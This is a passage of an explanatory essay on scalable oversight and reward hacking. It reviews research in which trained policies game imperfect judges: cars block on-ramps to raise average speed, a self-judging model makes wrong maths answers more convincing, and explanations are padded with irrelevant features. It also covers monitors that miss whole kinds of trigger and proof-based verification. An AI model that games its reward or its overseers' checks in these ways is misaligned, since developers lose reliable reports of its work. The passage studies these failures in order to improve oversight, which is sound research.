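The arguments so far treat a judge as either informed or not, but Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the more common difficulty is expense. People could understand any one of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on it, but an AI takes so many that doing this for all of them would be too expensive. Better methods of oversight would let a developer get more accurate judgments for the same money.

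Suppose a developer has $1 million for reviewers who cost $100 an hour. That pays for six minutes of review on each of 100,000 outputs, or ten hours on each if the policy could learn from only 1,000 scores. Shlegeris therefore wants to know how many scores powerful models will need. If larger models learn more from each score, it may be best to collect far fewer scores than developers do today and spend much more on each.

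The example of the two sorting programs suggests that oversight is a matter of degree. Suppose reviewers find the trigger with probability $d$, and give the program 0 when they do and about 9.8 when they don't. The flawed program's expected reward is then about $9.8(1-d)$, which falls below the slow program's 6 once $d$ exceeds about 39%. If reviewers instead gave −10 when they found the trigger, a detection probability of about 20% would be enough. Sound fast programs would still score close to 10.

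If reviewers consistently miss one kind of trigger, $d$ is zero for that kind, and a good average does not protect against it. The same is true of automated monitors.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a similar case about AI systems that carry out AI research. It argues that the volume of their output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single result becomes too hard for an expert to understand. It also warns that approving work without understanding it is meaningless, so approving outputs faster would not solve the problem.

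Shlegeris accepts that sufficiently subtle actions are effectively impossible to review, because a proper review would cost more than the whole AI project. But he expects much of the danger to come earlier, from models not much smarter than people, whose individual actions a developer could still understand by spending enough on them. Christiano and colleagues chose to work on the worst case because they fear that methods that work only while AI can't outsmart people could fail soon after AI reaches human level, leaving too little time to develop new ones.

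## How practical judges compare with a known truth

Researchers can measure the errors of a cheap or poorly informed judge on a task where they already know the truth. They train a policy on the judge's scores and have an oracle score the same outputs, without using the oracle's scores in training. Any difference between the two sets of scores is the judge's error. An oracle used this way isn't vacuous in any sense, because it exists, it separates good outputs from bad ones, and nobody could have deduced the judge's errors from the oracle's definition.

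Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the method for language models in 2022. Their gold reward model supplied the labels for training smaller proxy reward models and scored the policies optimised against those proxies.

A gold reward model only approximates the truth. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a large reward model as the truth in one experiment and found that a policy could hack that model too, given enough optimisation. An answer key or a complete list of cases is more reliable, but fewer tasks have one.

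### Which proxies are completely safe?

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can improve a proxy reward without any risk of lowering the true one. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$. A proxy $\tilde R$ and a true reward $R$ are *hackable* if there are two policies with

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) < J_{\tilde R}(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi').$$

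Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares equally about all three. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. This proxy sometimes gives two sets equal scores when one is better, but it never ranks a worse set above a better one.

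The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the whole house with probability 5/12 and otherwise does nothing. On average, it cleans 1.25 rooms and earns a proxy reward of 0.83. A robot that always cleans just the attic cleans one room and earns 1. The attic robot earns more proxy reward, but the owner is better off with the random one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy that can never be hacked is either equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it ranks every policy in the same order, or one of the two rewards is constant. A short proof works by mixing policies:

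1. Suppose that neither reward is constant and that the pair can't be hacked. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both average rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. So for any policy $\pi$, exactly one mixture $\pi_\alpha$ matches its true reward and exactly one mixture $\pi_\beta$ matches its proxy reward.
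4. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them beats $\pi$ under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
5. Therefore $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

This version needs policies that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues use a longer argument to reach the same conclusion for policies that make a new choice in each state.

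The theorem applies directly to a language model that receives one score per output, since its policy is a set of probabilities over outputs. If a test suite accepts even one bad sorting program, its reward and the true reward form a hackable pair. A policy that always writes that program gets an average reward of 1 from the suite but a true reward of 0. A policy that writes a correct program nine times in ten, and an obviously broken one otherwise, averages 0.9 on both.

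Restricting the policies to those that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because these sets still allow small changes in every direction. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always a non-constant proxy that can't be hacked and isn't equivalent to the true reward. Training, however, adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so it doesn't stay within a finite set.

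The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but it doesn't show that training will take it. It also covers pairs of policies that nobody needs to worry about, such as a pair in which one policy gets a poor dishwashing score but happens to solve climate change. The damage a fallible judge does in practice therefore depends on which policies training reaches.

### Measuring from a starting point

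Laidlaw and colleagues build that dependence into their definition. They start from a *base policy*, such as a chatbot before reinforcement learning, and require a proxy to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and doesn't count a merely mediocre result as hacking.

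In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when the cars drive roughly as people do. Optimising average speed produced cars that blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commuting time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

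They also prove a limit on the harm. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. Then

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the old one. It grows very quickly when the new policy does things that the base policy hardly ever did. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a policy that has raised its proxy reward by 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 6.25, the true reward has risen by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the bound is −0.5, and the true reward may have fallen.

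This supports the common practice of penalising a policy for straying from its starting point. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could also measure how much the penalty reduced the possible improvement. In the traffic simulation, the policy trained with the best of several such penalties achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In a simulation of pandemic restrictions, the equivalent figure was only 21%. Both policies avoided reward hacking, and a developer who saw only the proxy couldn't have told which of them had given up most of the possible gain. That developer also couldn't calculate $r$, which requires at least a sample of true rewards.

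### A model that marks its own work

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a language model as the judge of its own answers. Qwen3-4B, the model also used in the late-2025 benchmark, wrote four answers to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and judged them without seeing the correct one. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and compared the final answers with a key that played no part in the training. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by requiring a fixed answer format and turning off its reasoning mode.

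After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while accuracy fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. The wrong answers had become more convincing without becoming fancier. They were tidy and slightly shorter on average, but contained arithmetic errors.

Let $p$ be the judge's pass rate, $a$ the accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap between reported and real success is

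$$p - a = (1-a)f - am.$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of right ones, which gives a gap of 0.51. Training raised $f$, the share of wrong answers accepted, to about 0.91 and the gap to 0.735.

Zhou derives from this that the gap is at most $1-a$. This bound would hold for any judge, since no pass rate can exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. How close training came to the limit, which was 0.791 here, is more informative. When the model reasoned step by step and got 84% of a related set of problems right, the gap after training was 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. On a test of factual questions with 89% accuracy, there was no inflation. Self-judging is therefore most misleading on problems that a policy usually gets wrong, where developers have the most to gain from training.

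Other judges accepted the same bad answers. Llama-3.1-8B went from accepting 48% of wrong answers to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%, although neither was used in training. A panel of three models that all had to agree still accepted 55%. When Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. Adding judges gives little protection if they all accept the same mistakes. However, the effect appeared in only three of five runs when Gemma was both policy and judge.

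A small change to the judge's procedure made a much larger difference than a bigger panel. In a 128-problem audit, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. The same model could solve about 93% of these problems on its own, but seeing a finished answer had biased its judgments.

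The improvement occurs because a judge that answers independently of the policy and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, here about 7%. When used as a training reward, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

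Having a judge commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with the results of real tests. Committing first cut the gap between the two from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. The method also needs answers that either match or don't, and a judge that first drafted its own pension memo would have nothing definite to compare.

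Zhou also trained a policy on the answer key, which is a true-value oracle for final answers. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy stayed about the same instead of growing, and accuracy rose by only 0.03. One likely reason for the small gain is that a problem can't supply a preferred answer if all four attempts are wrong, which should happen on at least 39% of problems at this accuracy. Training also lasted only two rounds of 128 problems, so the small gain doesn't show that answer keys are weak rewards in general.

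### Damaging a perfect judge in seven ways

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built an oracle for one narrow task that can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, which an answer key can't do. A small access-control program allows or blocks a request based on features such as the tool, the user's role and the destination, and a language model has to explain the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can try them all.

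A set of features is a *sufficient reason* for a decision if no change to the other features would alter it. It is *minimal* if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. The oracle lists every minimal sufficient reason and calculates two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of the features an explanation cites that belong to some minimal reason. Recall $Q$ is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The score is

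$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q},$$

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision and an explanation cites eight, including those three. Recall is 1, precision is 0.375, and the score is about 0.55. The oracle scores how well the explanation fits the access-control program. It has no access to the language model's own reasons for writing it.

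The researchers then damaged this oracle in seven ways that resemble the shortcuts developers take. For each damaged judge, they measured the *selection error*, how often it prefers the worse of two explanations (a tie counts as half). They then trained Qwen3-4B on each judge for 150 steps. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two separate runs.

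| Judge | Shortcut | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy reading | Misreads 15% of the features as cited or uncited | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
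| Coarse categories | Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access program's rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model reader | Uses another model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall-only judges do not lower their scores when an explanation cites irrelevant features, so the policy learned to add them, and its explanations ended up citing between seven and nine features on average. On new access programs, the sufficiency judge gave a score of 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

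The outcome-only judge failed differently. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight samples in a group usually got the same score, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Random misreading mostly weakened the signal. With ten features and a 15% error rate per feature, the judge misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations. At a 5% error rate, the final score was 0.821, close to the exact oracle's.

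The judge with outdated rules did no measurable harm, even though dropping the most important rule changes the decision on a tenth of requests. It often gave the wrong score, but it usually ranked two explanations correctly. The language-model reader was also harmless, although the researchers had informally expected the policy to hack it.

They estimate the true score lost, compared with training on the exact oracle, as roughly $\beta s u$, where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that produce an update. The multiplier $\beta$ was 1.81 for judges that overrate explanations and 0.77 for judges that underrate them. An overgenerous judge rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can easily adopt, whereas a harsh one mostly fails to reward good examples.

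The numbers didn't carry over to other set-ups. In ten more runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency judge lowered the true score every time, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and several planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The multipliers shrank to 0.565 and 0.175. The results still support two pieces of qualitative advice, which are to test whether a judge ranks outputs correctly before training on it and, if it has to err, to make it too strict.

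Arunkumar and colleagues also tested their trained models on real access rules that organisations had published. The model that had learned to pad its explanations still cited nearly every feature, with a precision of only 0.702. It nevertheless had the highest average $F_1$, at 0.779, because citing irrelevant features lowered the score only slightly on those rules. The oracle calculated every score exactly, but a model with an obvious fault still ranked first because $F_1$ didn't fully capture what the researchers wanted from an explanation.

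### What a better judge is worth

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists three conditions that a good verifier should meet. It should be *sound*, so that its acceptances track the truth. It should be *cheap*, so that checking an output takes far fewer resources than producing one. It should be *robust under optimisation*, so that a policy trained against it can't systematically earn reward for false claims. A true-value oracle is sound by definition, but the definition doesn't specify what resources it needs. The self-judging model in Zhou's experiment met only the second condition.

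They also calculate what an imperfect judge costs in best-of-N sampling, where a judge picks one output from $N$ candidates. Suppose the true values $G$ and the judge's scores $S$ both follow bell curves, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation $\rho$. We can split the true value into a part that the judge sees and a part that it doesn't:

$$G = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

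where $Z$ is independent of $S$. Choosing the highest $S$ does nothing to select for $Z$, which averages zero, so the expected true value of the chosen output is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)\big] \approx \rho\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

for large $N$.

Suppose a ministry commissions 16 pension memos and has a judge whose scores correlate 0.5 with their true value. If the values follow a bell curve, an oracle would pick a memo worth, on average, 1.77 standard deviations more than the mean, and the judge would pick one worth 0.88 more. The judge would need about 2,900 memos to choose from to do as well as the oracle does with 16.

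Under the simpler large-$N$ approximation, the judge needs $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates. Here that is $16^4$, or 65,536, about 23 times too many. Reddy and Karmakar report this failure of their approximation and recommend the exact formula for realistic numbers of candidates.

The bell-curve model also has a more serious limitation. It predicts that a weak judge slows improvement, but never that choosing from more candidates makes the result worse, as happened in one test with very short programs. The true score of the judge's pick peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while selection by running the programs reached 0.83. In a richer programming language, the true score of a similar judge's picks levelled off instead.

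Correlation can also understate how well a judge selects outputs. A language model that judged real Python programs without running them had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results, but its picks from 32 candidates achieved about 74% of the best possible score. Best-of-N depends on which candidates the judge ranks highest, while ordinary correlation also reflects how the judge spaces its scores. A version of the formula based on rankings predicted that judge's results with a median error of 4%.

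The researchers then trained a small language model on short Python problems for 400 steps, using four rewards. The first came from a simple reward model that never changed. The second and third came from copies of that model, which the researchers updated every 25 steps with fresh labels for 10% of the recent programs. A language model supplied the labels for one copy, and the researchers ran the programs to get labels for the other. The fourth reward was the test result itself.

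| Reward | Score under that reward at the end | Peak test score | Test score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Updated with a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

The fixed reward model gave the highest score to the policy that wrote the worst programs, most of them meaningless fragments. Running real tests on one program in ten prevented most of that damage, and achieved 86% of the final score reached by testing every program. These results come from a single run of each kind, and every run ended below its peak, including the one that used real tests throughout. The programs also ran in isolation, so a bad one could do no harm before the next correction.

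### How far sound checks reach

That experiment used tests as the truth, but a test suite would almost certainly accept the sorting program that fails on one list in $2^{64}$. A proof checker, which confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, would reject that program, as it would any invalid argument, however persuasive.

Finding proofs used to take experts years, which made formal proof impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A separate program, Rocq, checked them, so nobody has to read them all.

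The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small programs that engineers had already written to run the libraries on large numbers of test inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to inputs of under 64 megabytes. That allows more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ different inputs, far more than the $2^{64}$ lists in the sorting example. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists some of the bugs that the project found and that years of ordinary testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

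Each proof guarantees only the property it establishes. These proofs show that a single-threaded program, running on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system, will finish without crashing, making a memory error or failing one of its built-in checks. A sorting program that returned every list unsorted could meet these conditions. To rule it out, somebody has to also specify that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order.

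In a second Anthropic project, Claude found more bugs when it was told the rules the code should follow. The project tested ways of finding *logic bugs*, where software breaks a rule that its developers intended but may never have written down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports the results for 21 known bugs. A version of Claude that tried to prove the code correct by informal argument found 8 of them when it had to work out the rules itself, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. Ordinary code review by the same model found 11 without the supplied rules and 20 with them. A bug counted as found only if an input made the faulty program and its repaired version behave differently, so the repaired version acted as the oracle.

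Mathematics is the most favourable case because a famous conjecture has an exact statement. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it as code for the proof checker Lean, without a conventional paper. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two organisations reviewed the code and confirmed the proof.

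The sorting program is nearly as favourable a case. Its requirement takes a few lines to write, and a single proof that the program meets it would cover all $2^{64}$ lists. If the program is wrong on even one list, no such proof exists, and the step where an attempted proof fails may help a programmer find that list.

For the pension memo, a checker could confirm the arithmetic and prove that a forecasting program correctly implements its equations, but it could not prove that the reform will leave pensioners better off in 2060. Researchers could still test judges of such memos on past proposals. Reddy and Karmakar propose giving an AI system only text from before a certain date and scoring its claims against what happened later. A judge limited to what people knew in 1985 could rate pension proposals from that year, and researchers could compare the ratings with what happened over the next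 forty years. They would have far fewer cases than they have programs, and they would see outcomes only for reforms that governments adopted.
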